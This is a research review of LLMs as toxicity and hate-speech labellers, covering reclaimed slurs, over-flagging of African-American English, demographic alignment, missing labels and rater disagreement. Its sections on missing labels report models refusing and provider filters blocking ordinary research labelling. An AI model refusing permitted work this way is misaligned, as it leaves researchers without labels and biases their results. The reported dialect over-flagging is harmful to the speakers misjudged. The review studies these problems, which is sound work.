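Chance and Pattichis (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, built a corpus of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the slur for gay men). Members of the communities concerned labelled the posts. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used this corpus to test LLMs. At least five raters judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed, assuming that the writer belonged to the community. In about 59% of the posts, a majority of raters judged that it was.

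Chance and Chang tested four general LLMs (GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and paired each with a moderation model from the same family. Cohen's kappa with the raters' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all posts, and varied by slur:

- On the b-word, agreement was highest.
- On the f-word, it was slightly positive for some model families and negative for others.
- On the n-word, nearly every model scored below zero. The exception was Llama 3, at 0.04.

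The moderation models did no better as a group than the general ones. With the basic prompt, no model was right more often than a program that calls every post reclaimed. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed post. LlamaGuard 3's written policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which on a plain reading doesn't cover a term of affection, but the model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. OpenAI's moderation model gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate and harassment, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word a hate score close to zero. Changing its threshold would therefore reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

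With 100 posts per slur, the standard error of kappa is roughly 0.1, so a score slightly below zero is hard to distinguish from zero. The models are also old, and WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

The basic prompt also didn't tell the models to assume, as the raters did, that the writer belonged to the community. Without that assumption, "derogatory" may be a sensible guess for a post with the n-word. A second prompt included the assumption, along with definitions, and the section on prompts covers the effect. The human labels are open to question too, since Chance and Pattichis found that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within each community, and they doubt that membership alone makes someone's labels a reliable gold standard.

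### African-American English

Dialect can mislead a labeller even when the text contains no slurs. African-American English (AAE) has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions, and a labeller unfamiliar with them may mistake ordinary talk for hostility.

The problem is older than LLM labelling. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive as other tweets. The human annotators of those datasets had already labelled AAE tweets offensive more often. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters became less likely to call it offensive.

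Mentioning the dialect of a tweet makes human annotators more careful, but it seems to have the opposite effect on LLMs. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers put tweets in AAE into categories such as "hate" and "offensive" more often than tweets in standard American English, and had a higher false-positive rate on them. Mentioning the dialect in the LLM's prompt made this worse.

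The experiment also shows how the bias spreads. If an LLM flags harmless tweets more often when they contain features of African American English, a classifier trained on its labels will learn to treat those features as signs of hate in every text it later classifies. Replacing crowd workers with an LLM therefore doesn't give researchers training data free of this bias.

Tweets in the two dialects may differ in content as well as grammar, so part of the difference in how often they are flagged could be legitimate. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, kept the content fixed. He wrote 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in a standard and an AAE version, and had 19 LLMs label them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, with an average gap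 of 9 percentage points across all 19. All 19 labelled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 points.

These gaps are much smaller than the gap for professional tone, where the AAE versions of a separate set of self-introductions scored 77 points lower. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not read quite like what an AAE speaker would write. He didn't ask people to label the messages, and human raters have also shown a bias against AAE, so the gap between LLMs and people could be smaller than 9 points.

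Dialect affects labels more than an explicit sign of race does. In another of Törnberg's experiments, giving the person in a text a name associated with Black people raised the share of "aggressive" labels by only about 1 percentage point. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) likewise found that dialect markers flip LLMs' hate speech labels more often than explicit markers of identity, though larger models were more robust. A researcher who checks for bias by swapping names could easily miss the effect of dialect.

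The usual check against human labels could also miss such a gap, as Törnberg warns. If a researcher validates an LLM on 500 comments and 5% are in AAE, a 9-point gap would add about two flags among those 25 comments.

### Whose judgement do the labels match?

If Black and white raters, or men and women, judge toxicity differently, an LLM's labels might be closer to one group's view. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found little sign of this. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash texts from four datasets, two on toxicity and one each on offensiveness and politeness, using three prompts per dataset. They compared every LLM label with every individual rater's label and used regression to see what predicts a match.

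The estimated probability of a match stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group. The favoured group also changed with the dataset. The LLMs agreed more often with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white raters on toxicity in a dataset called NLPositionality. The model, the prompt and above all the disagreement among the human raters predicted a match far better than demographics did. (For disagreement, this is partly arithmetic, because any label matches fewer people when the raters are split.)

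In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) correlated labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with the average label from each demographic group, using five datasets with about 220,000 human labels. The correlation was lower for Black raters than for white raters in all five datasets. Other differences, such as the one between men and women, disappeared or reversed in some datasets.

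Even so, demographics explained very little. A regression on gender and ethnicity had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how much the regression explains) of 0.015. This rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added other factors, including how hard the comment was to label, how easily the rater took offence and how closely the rater agreed with others of the same group.

The two studies can both be right about their own data, because they measured different things. Brown and colleagues combined all non-white raters into one group. Asian raters far outnumber Black raters in NLPositionality, so a gap specific to Black raters could fail to show up in the combined figure.

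The studies even disagree about white raters in NLPositionality. Brown and colleagues found that the LLMs matched these raters less often than other raters, while Alipour and colleagues found that the LLMs' labels correlated most strongly with theirs. The two studies measured agreement differently. An LLM that flags a lot will match individual raters who flag a lot, but a correlation ignores the overall level of flagging and depends on whether the two sets of labels rise and fall together. The prompts also differed. Alipour and colleagues asked the LLMs the raters' original question about hate speech, while Brown and colleagues asked about toxicity.

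Group size may account for some of the gap between Black and white raters. An average of one or two people's ratings is noisier than an average of five, and noise lowers a correlation even if the LLM is not biased towards either group. Black raters make up less than 14% of raters in four of the five datasets. But they make up about a third in the fifth, *Annotators with Attitudes*, and the gap appears there too, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

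A small average effect of demographics doesn't rule out the dialect bias, since comments in AAE may be a tiny part of these datasets. Averaging by race also hides much of the variation in raters' beliefs within each group. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call AAE toxic.

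Some researchers try to estimate a group's views by telling an LLM to answer as one of its members. Giorgi and colleagues compared these personas with human raters and found that the personas have biases, but that these differ significantly from the human raters' biases. A persona is therefore a poor substitute for asking members of the group.

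## What happens to comments that get no usable label?

An LLM labeller doesn't always return a label. It may refuse the request, or the company that hosts the model may block the request first. Human annotators also leave some comments unlabelled. The researcher then has to drop the comment, guess its label or ask again, and that choice can change how toxic a forum appears to be.

Labels go missing in five main ways:

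- The model refuses. Its reply arrives like any other, so a script has to recognise the refusal from the wording.
- The provider's content filter blocks the request. The filter is separate software that checks what goes into the model and what comes out, and the researcher usually gets an error instead of a reply.
- The answer is unreadable, because the model ignored the requested format or ran past the length limit.
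- The model or a human rater answers "unclear" or "hard to say". This is a valid answer, but it doesn't settle whether the comment is toxic.
- A human rater skips the comment, which leaves an empty cell.

### How do researchers detect a missing label?

Researchers can easily identify blocked requests if they keep the error messages. *MultiQ&A* (2025), which collected about 2.3 million answers to quiz questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, recorded 2,293 content-filter failures separately from ordinary service errors. The error type also showed whether the filter had blocked the input (1,212 cases) or the output (1,081). A script that lumps all errors together can't separate comments blocked for their content from those lost to network faults, which probably have nothing to do with content.

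Refusals are harder to detect. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) studied how three small models answer questions about American and North Korean people. The researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". Searching only for the straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used the curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Including those raised the ratio of refusals about North Koreans to refusals about Americans from 1.15 to 1.76 for the model that refused. The researchers also counted any reply under 50 characters as a refusal, which would not work for labelling because a correct answer can be a single letter.

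An LLM can search for refusals instead. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), in which models edited social media posts, found that an LLM recognised refusals better than keyword matching did. But some replies are hard even for people to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between two human annotators was 97% for full refusals and only 49% for partial ones. In a labelling study, a partial refusal might be a short lecture about hateful language followed by the answer "B". That reply contains a label, so researchers have no reason to treat it as missing.

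A stricter script counts more answers as unreadable. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, asked seven LLMs whether posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, were rude, intolerant or threatening. They wanted a bare "yes" or "no" but also accepted variants such as "Response: yes". Lenient rules like this recover more labels, but they can also produce false ones. For example, Yue and Vance's script would label a reply that began "A moderator would" as "very toxic", because it looks for the first standalone option letter.

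Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used a much stricter rule. They asked three LLMs for the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unclear", to at most four decimal places, and rejected any reply whose probabilities did not add up to within a millionth of 1. A reply that rated all three equally likely, at 0.3333 each, would fail because the total is 0.9999. This rule could remove the comments for which a model's probabilities are most evenly split.

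### How many labels go missing?

Wang and Li had language models label 3,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, gave valid answers for all of them, while the open model Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer for 26.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini relabel HateBench, a collection of machine-written texts about identity groups, and then label a new set generated in much the same way. For a human comparison, *Quantitative Analysis* describes a five-person research group that worked in pairs to label 500 posts. The project is small, so its rate is only a rough guide.

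| Labeller | Texts | No usable label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 (Wang and Li) | 3,000 | 0 | |
| Qwen3-32B (Wang and Li) | 3,000 | 26 (0.9%) | Failed the format check |
| GPT-5 mini, original HateBench (Becker and colleagues) | 7,838 | 29 (0.4%) | Not one of the allowed labels |
| GPT-5 mini, new texts (Becker and colleagues) | 16,524 | 124 (0.8%) | Not one of the allowed labels |
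| gpt-oss-20b, rudeness (Chou and colleagues) | 1,306 | 43 (3.3%) | Exceeded the length limit |
| GPT-5 on Microsoft Azure, rudeness (Chou and colleagues) | 1,306 | 136 (10.4%) | Blocked by the filter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google, rudeness (Chou and colleagues) | 1,306 | 1 (0.1%) | Blocked by the filter |
| Pairs of people (*Quantitative Analysis*) | 500 | 20 (4%) | One or both left no label |

Filters cause by far the largest losses in the table. Chou and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and Grok 4 through Azure, and each had 138 posts blocked in the rudeness test. The two models come from different companies, so the matching counts suggest that Azure's filter blocked the posts, not the models themselves. In the test for threats, the filter blocked between 255 and 324 posts per model.

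A filter can also make a model unusable for a task. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which of two chatbot replies to a sensitive statement was more heavily moderated. Gemini blocked every request for safety reasons, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This doesn't show that Gemini can't label toxic comments, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one blocked post in the rudeness test in Chou and colleagues' study and none in the other two tests.

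A model's block rate on one task doesn't carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 3,000 of Wang and Li's hate speech requests, but a filter blocked it on 155 of 600 attempts in *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories. The filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model from the same company, on 585 of 600 attempts, though the model scored at least 0.91 on the 14 it answered. A researcher who switches to a stronger model could lose most of the labels, and the only good way to find out whether this will happen is a trial run on the actual comments.

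Refusal rates can also change during a study. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce neutral Wikipedia text about social issues, and found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel, with no announcement from OpenAI. If a model used for labelling changed in the same way halfway through a project, comments on one topic would start to disappear from the data.

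### Should a refusal count as "toxic"?

Chou and colleagues counted every blocked post as a "yes", reasoning that the filter targets the same kind of content as a moderator. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a study of hateful memes, did the same with refusals. GPT-4o mini refused 144 of 487 memes, and the study coded them all as hateful with a confidence of 0.9. Nearly a third of the labels therefore came from this rule rather than from the model's answers.

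A block is weak evidence for a specific label, because the provider's filter and the researcher's question use different definitions. A post that describes a violent crime might trigger a filter without being rude. Counting a block as a "yes" can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Bluesky's moderators had labelled 520 of the posts in the rudeness test as rude. If all 136 blocked posts were among them, the "yes" for 26% of the rude posts came from Azure's filter, not GPT-5.

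Chou and colleagues treated the open models differently, dropping their over-length answers. A missing label on a rude post could therefore raise a commercial model's true-positive rate but not an open model's, which makes their comparison of the two groups slightly uneven.

Dropping the comment is the simplest option, but it can mean losing labelled comments too. Yue and Vance study reply threads, so they left out a whole thread of their 5% sample if Sonnet gave no option letter for even one comment in it. This removed 198 threads. Under the gold labels, 9% of the comments in those threads were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the remaining sample. The 9% includes the many comments that Sonnet did label, so the unlabelled ones may differ more from the rest. But even if the dropped threads held 2,000 comments, putting them back would raise the sample's toxic share by only about 0.05 percentage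 points.

Qwen gave no usable label for 26 comments, so Wang and Li dropped them from the data for all three models. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it means the least reliable model's failures determine which comments the study covers. Fifteen of the 26 came from Reddit, 11 from Twitter and none from YouTube. With 1,000 comments per platform, the effect is small, but a larger imbalance could distort a comparison between platforms.

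Retrying a request makes sense after a network fault or formatting slip. Lipphardt and colleagues retried invalid GPT-4o answers up to five times, but they had set the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero. At that setting, a model will often repeat the same invalid answer.

When only a few comments lack a usable label, the best solution is to have people label them. Becker and colleagues did this for the 124 invalid labels in their new set, but kept the 29 invalid labels from the original HateBench as a separate outcome.

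### What does "unclear" count as?

In Wang and Li's data, this choice can change the share of hate speech considerably. After they dropped the 26 failures, 2,974 comments remained. Human raters labelled 2,033 of these "no", 187 "unclear" and 754 "yes", with tied votes settled by a random draw. The share of hate speech is 25.4% if "unclear" counts as "no", 27.1% if the researcher drops those comments, and 31.6% if it counts as "yes". How a researcher treats the 187 "unclear" comments can therefore affect the result far more than how they treat the 26 failures.

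Researchers often make this choice in a single line of the methods section. Sachdeva and Boudol merged the three answers into two when they built their human scale. Yue and Vance count "hard to say" as non-toxic for both crowd raters and LLMs. The same rule should apply to people and models. If a study drops comments that people found unclear but counts a model's "unclear" as "no", part of the gap between people and the model will come from how the answers were coded.

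A post can also lack a gold label when every rater answered, as in HateXplain when all three raters chose different labels. Comparisons that exclude such posts leave out some of the hardest cases.

### Why do missing labels bias the results?

The evidence suggests that labels don't go missing at random, so dropping the comments that lack them may bias a study's results as well as make them slightly less precise. When Becker and colleagues labelled their 124 invalid cases by hand, 70 (56%) were hate speech, compared with 31% of the whole set of 16,524 texts.

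The most detailed evidence on which texts models refuse comes from a task other than labelling. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine LLMs to rewrite toxic posts without the toxicity. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the posts, depending on the model and the dataset. For nearly every model, a toxicity classifier rated the refused posts as more toxic than the dataset's average.

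Refusals also varied with the subject of the post. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the full data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. Swearing was a poor predictor of refusal, since only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word.

Models probably refuse to label posts much less often than these rates suggest, because a label can be one letter, while a rewrite requires the model to produce a new version of a hateful post. Im and colleagues also counted a rewrite as a refusal if the model added moral advice, and their models were mostly small or old. The kinds of posts that models refuse may be more similar across the two tasks than the refusal rates. If a model also refuses to label the most toxic posts and those about nationality or religion, a study that drops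 refusals will underestimate toxicity overall, and hostility towards foreigners and religious groups in particular.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose an LLM labels a forum's 1,000 comments, refuses 60 and flags 188 of the other 940. If the researcher drops the refusals, the toxic share is 188 ÷ 940, or 20.0%. This assumes that the refused comments are toxic at the same rate as the others, so that 12 of the 60 are toxic. Without that assumption, the researcher can still work out the lowest and highest possible shares:

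lowest share = flags ÷ all comments = 188 ÷ 1,000 = 18.8%

highest share = (flags + missing labels) ÷ all comments = 248 ÷ 1,000 = 24.8%

The difference between the bounds always equals the share of missing labels, which is 6 percentage points here. The 20.0% figure is near the bottom of the range, so it is probably too low if models tend to refuse toxic comments. If 40 of the 60 refused comments are toxic, the toxic share is 22.8%.

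An error of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second forum also has 1,000 comments, and the LLM refuses none and flags 210, or 21.0%. When the researcher drops the refusals, the first forum looks slightly less toxic than the second, but it is more toxic if 40 of the refused comments are toxic.

When few labels are missing, the bias is small even if they are concentrated in one kind of comment. Dropping Becker and colleagues' 124 cases would have lowered the share of hate speech in their set from 30.6% to 30.4%. With 10% of the labels missing, as in the Azure rudeness test, the bounds would be 10 percentage points apart. The researcher can narrow them by having people label the unlabelled comments, or a random sample if there are too many. The bounds are also valid only if the model's labels are correct, and correcting for wrong labels requires a separate sample labelled by people.

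### What should a study report?

A study should give separate counts of refusals, filter blocks, technical failures, unreadable answers and "unclear" answers for each model. It should also report how many comments the human raters skipped. *EnigmaForge* comes close, with columns for filtered, failed, invalid and answered requests, but its "answered" column includes the invalid answers. A study that borrows this format therefore also needs a column for usable labels.

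A study should break down the counts by whatever it compares, such as platforms, topics or target groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend this for refusals in bias audits, because an overall rate can hide that most refusals concern one group. A study with human labels should also report the share of comments that humans labelled toxic among those the model failed to label.

Readers also need the rules behind the counts: how the researchers recognised refusals, how often they retried, and whether they dropped each kind of missing label or counted it as toxic or non-toxic. The model's version and the dates of labelling matter because refusals change without notice. So does the route to the model. By GPT-4o's count in Lipphardt and colleagues' study, the Gemini and ChatGPT websites each moderated 18% of replies, compared with 9% and 13% when the researchers reached the models through the companies'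 programming interfaces. (GPT-4o's judgements agreed only slightly with those of the human judges.)

Finally, the study should give the lowest and highest values its main result could take, depending on what the missing labels would have been. If its conclusion holds at both, the missing labels can't change it.

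## Is the disagreement model error or real ambiguity?

When an LLM's label differs from the gold label, the LLM may be wrong. But reasonable people may also disagree about the comment, in which case the gold label only records the majority vote. Researchers call this kind of reasonable disagreement human label variation.

Human raters often disagree about whether a tweet is offensive. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested LLMs on MD-Agreement, a set of 10,753 tweets. Five trained raters labelled each tweet as offensive or not. All five agreed on 42% of the tweets, four of the five agreed on 29%, and the vote was three to two on 28%. In one three-to-two vote, two raters found "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" offensive.

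Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness, but probably not most of it. If raters made mistakes at random, nobody could predict from a post's text how divided they would be. Ni and colleagues trained a small model on human votes on Gab posts, and its predictions of how divided raters would be on new posts had a correlation of 0.55 with how divided they actually were. So the text accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

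### Texts that divide both people and LLMs

The best evidence for ambiguity comes from outside toxicity research. Nakamura and colleagues took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes. The concepts closest to toxicity were negative campaigning and emotive rhetoric. For each concept, 13 LLMs and three people labelled the same 100 texts using the same written codebook. The three people were the researchers themselves, all PhD students in political science. They did no practice coding and didn't discuss hard cases, so that they would have only the information the LLMs had.

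The table divides the studies into two groups by how well the three coders agreed.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between LLMs and coders (all LLMs except Mistral 7B) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| LLMs' agreement with one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
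| LLMs' agreement with one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two LLMs disagree when the coders are unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Chance that two LLMs disagree when the coders are split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

All the LLMs except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The LLMs also agreed with a coder less often when the other two coders disagreed, but part of that drop is unavoidable, because no label can match every coder when they are split. The last two rows avoid this problem because they compare the LLMs only with each other. Two LLMs were about three times as likely to disagree on a text that split the coders as on one they agreed on, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the text or the codebook.

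Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts from each study. The workers disagreed more with each other on the texts that had divided the coders, and they agreed with the coders less than the LLMs did. The codebooks also caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent LLMs agreed more with the coders.

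These results don't directly apply to toxicity. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, which would have made the human standard harder for LLMs to match. On the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, LLMs do worse than even an untrained crowd worker.

We also can't use disagreement between LLMs to find a bias that they all share. If all 13 models flagged the same harmless comment, they would agree and the comment would look easy to label. This is a risk with toxicity, because all seven of Yue and Vance's LLMs over-flag comments with many second-person words.

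### Do people and LLMs share one idea of hate speech?

Normalised xRR can help distinguish model error from real ambiguity. If people and LLMs had the same idea of hate speech and merely applied it inconsistently, the score would be close to 1. Piot and colleagues found much lower scores on all three datasets. The cross-kappas in the table are calculated from their other figures.

| | HateXplain (English) | Measuring Hate Speech (English) | DETESTS (Spanish) |
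| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts on which all three raters agreed | 69% | 70% | 87% |
| Average kappa between two raters | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Average kappa between two LLMs | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cross-kappa between raters and LLMs | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Normalised xRR | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The Spanish result is the hardest to explain by ambiguity. The raters agreed on most of the posts, so there was relatively little ambiguity, yet the LLMs' labels matched the raters' no more closely than they did in English.

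Most of the disagreement on these datasets looks like model error. But Piot and colleagues tested compressed versions of three small models and gave them no definition of hate speech. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek hardly agreed with the human majority, with kappas below 0.06, while Mistral Nemo's kappas were about 0.3. We can infer little from these results about how a current model would do with the raters' instructions.

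### Comments that no rater flagged

Yue and Vance's news comments provide evidence of bias in newer models. Even among comments with no votes against them, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 42.9% of those with four or more second-person words, compared with 8.3% of those with none.

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the 42.9%. Suppose 43% of people would find a certain comment toxic. The chance that none of four raters would call it toxic is 0.57⁴, or about 11%, so few comments like this would end up in the group with no toxic votes. A labeller that differed from the gold labels only as much as people differ from each other would flag far fewer comments in that group.

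With only four raters, though, a comment that one person in ten would call toxic still has a 66% chance of getting no toxic votes. The group with no votes must therefore include some mildly objectionable comments, and these may be more common among comments with many "you"s. To check for this, Yue and Vance built a statistical model of the raters and used it to simulate a labeller that responds only to how toxic people would find a comment. Deeper in reply threads, where "you" is more common, the simulated labeller's false-positive rate rose by at most 0.24 percentage points per level of replies, while Haiku's rose by 1.02. Mild toxicity that the four raters didn't flag can therefore explain at most about a quarter of Haiku's rise.

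Another objection is that the original raters saw each comment alone, so they might have missed hostility in replies that look harmless out of context. Xenos and colleagues had five new raters label 9,903 of the replies with the parent comment (the one being answered) in view. These raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

The new raters were different people, so seeing the parent comment may not explain the whole drop. But if the original raters had missed a lot of hostility, the share of replies labelled toxic should have gone up. The new raters' labels also show no rise in toxicity deeper in the threads. Moderators at Civil Comments, the news sites' commenting platform, had approved 819,777 of the comments without votes. Haiku's false positives rose with depth among those too.

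Yue and Vance also consider whether speaking directly to someone is a subtle form of toxicity that the raters' guidelines didn't cover. But Haiku also over-flagged comments with a second-person word on Wikipedia talk pages and Reddit, where they used labels for personal attacks and abuse that explicitly include attacks on the person addressed. In the pronoun experiments, changing "you" to "they" removed some of the flags, which also suggests a reaction to the word itself.

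### Are LLMs less certain when people disagree?

An LLM that handled ambiguity well would be confident when labelling clear comments and less certain about comments that people disagree on. Lu, Ma and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3. The models' accuracy against the majority label fell sharply as disagreement among the raters increased. The last row shows how often one of the five raters, picked at random, would match the majority.

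| | All five raters agreed | Four to one | Three to two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six commercial models, average | 88% | 72% | 57% |
| Six open models, average | 86% | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 81% | 60% |
| One of the five raters | 100% | 80% | 60% |

When the panel split three to two, GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 57% of tweets, compared with 60% for a rater from the panel. GPT-4o did about as well as a rater on all but the unanimous tweets. Even on those, the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, and a sixth person would sometimes disagree with the other five.

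To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model about each tweet at five temperatures, from 0 to 1, and took the share of "offensive" answers. They then squared the difference between this share and the share of raters who called the tweet offensive. GPT-4o's average squared difference was 0.05 on tweets where the raters were unanimous and 0.19 on tweets where they split three to two.

For comparison, a model that never changed its answer and matched the majority on 60% of the tweets that split annotators three to two would score 0.24. A model whose five answers also split three to two would score between 0 and 0.04. GPT-4o was much closer to the model that never changes its answer. Across the models tested for consistency, kappa between repeated runs stayed above 0.75 even on these tweets.

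Lu and colleagues call the models' tendency to repeat their answers across runs overconfidence. Because of this tendency, repeated runs of one model can't replace a panel of people. But a person asked about the same tweet five times would probably also repeat their answer, so the result doesn't show that the models are more consistent than individual raters. Ni and colleagues distinguish confidence about the majority label from a prediction of how the votes split. If 60% of raters choose a label, a model can be rightly certain that it is the majority label, but that certainty doesn't predict how the other 40% voted.

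Newer models can output label probabilities directly, and these match the human votes somewhat more closely than a single label does. Wang and Li tested this on 2,235 comments from Measuring Hate Speech that had at least two raters. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human votes was 0.178 with the probabilities and 0.232 with only the most likely label. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 0.268 and 0.293.

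The improvement was between 9% and 23% for the three models on hate speech, but close to 50% on a task about opinion in news sentences, so the probabilities added less information about raters' disagreement on hate speech. Raters agreed most on the comments for which a model's probabilities were most concentrated on one answer, but the relationship was inconsistent at middling levels of certainty. The prompt asked how likely each label was to be appropriate, not how many people would choose it, so a model could follow the instructions and still predict the votes badly.

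Training models on the raters' votes helps more. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence score that matched the split among the raters. On MD-Agreement tweets the model had not seen, the correlation between its stated probabilities and the human votes rose from 0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.63 after standard training on majority labels alone. Much of the overconfidence may therefore come from training models to give a single correct answer.

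### Does reasoning help to predict the votes?

Reasoning might help a model account for the different ways people would read a post, but it might also lead the model to pick one answer and justify it. Ni and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of annotators would choose a label. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to think step by step, with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

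Across all five datasets, the reasoning models did worse than the chat models on the texts that divided people most. They came closer to the human share in only 18% of the comparisons. Thinking step by step helped the chat models in 70% of the comparisons, but making the reasoning models think for longer brought little improvement.

Ni and colleagues also read 40 texts on which a reasoning model and a chat model had made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat model took more account of how people's backgrounds differ.

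Only one of the datasets, the Gab corpus, is about hate speech, and its results are mixed. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of raters who called a post hateful, when the prompt contained no examples.

| | Random Gab posts | Gab posts that divided raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat models | 0.229 | 0.233 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Reasoning models | 0.177 | 0.222 |

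The reasoning models were the most accurate on random posts, but on divided posts the chat models did better when they thought step by step. The divided posts were those on which between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, so a program that always answered "half" would be off by at most 0.167. Even the best LLM did worse, with an average gap of 0.170. That program would be useless on random posts, but the comparison shows that the LLMs often predicted a clear majority, or the wrong majority, when people were nearly evenly split.

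### A test that separates ambiguity from bias

Ambiguity and bias produce different patterns of error. If ambiguity is the cause, a labeller's errors should occur mainly on contested comments and go in both directions. The labeller would flag roughly 40% of the tweets that two of five raters called offensive, and miss roughly 40% of those that three called offensive. A biased labeller would also make errors on comments that people agree about, and most of those errors would go in one direction.

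The table applies this test to three of the models from 2024. It shows the share of tweets each model flagged, calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores that Lu, Ma and colleagues report.

| Raters who called the tweet offensive | Number of tweets | One of the five raters | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 3,669 | 0% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 2,043 | 20% | 19% | 29% | 53% |
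| 2 of 5 | 1,673 | 40% | 39% | 51% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,389 | 60% | 59% | 74% | 91% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,113 | 80% | 80% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 of 5 | 866 | 100% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

GPT-4o flagged tweets at almost the same rates as a randomly chosen rater, except when all five raters agreed. It made 58% of its errors on tweets that split the raters three to two and only 13% on unanimous ones, as we would expect if the errors came from ambiguity. Gemini 1.5 flagged a fifth of the tweets that no rater found offensive, but missed only 1% of those that all five found offensive. Human disagreement can't explain such one-sided errors on tweets where the raters agreed. Claude 3.5 was between the other two models.

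One-sided errors can also come from a low threshold. A labeller might rank comments much as people do but flag them at a lower level of toxicity, and Gemini's steady rise from 20% to 99% fits this pattern. Sachdeva and Boudol found the same pattern in nine newer LLMs, which flag more readily than people but rank comments in nearly the same order. A researcher can fix a low threshold by raising it, which is easier than correcting a bias towards a particular kind of comment.

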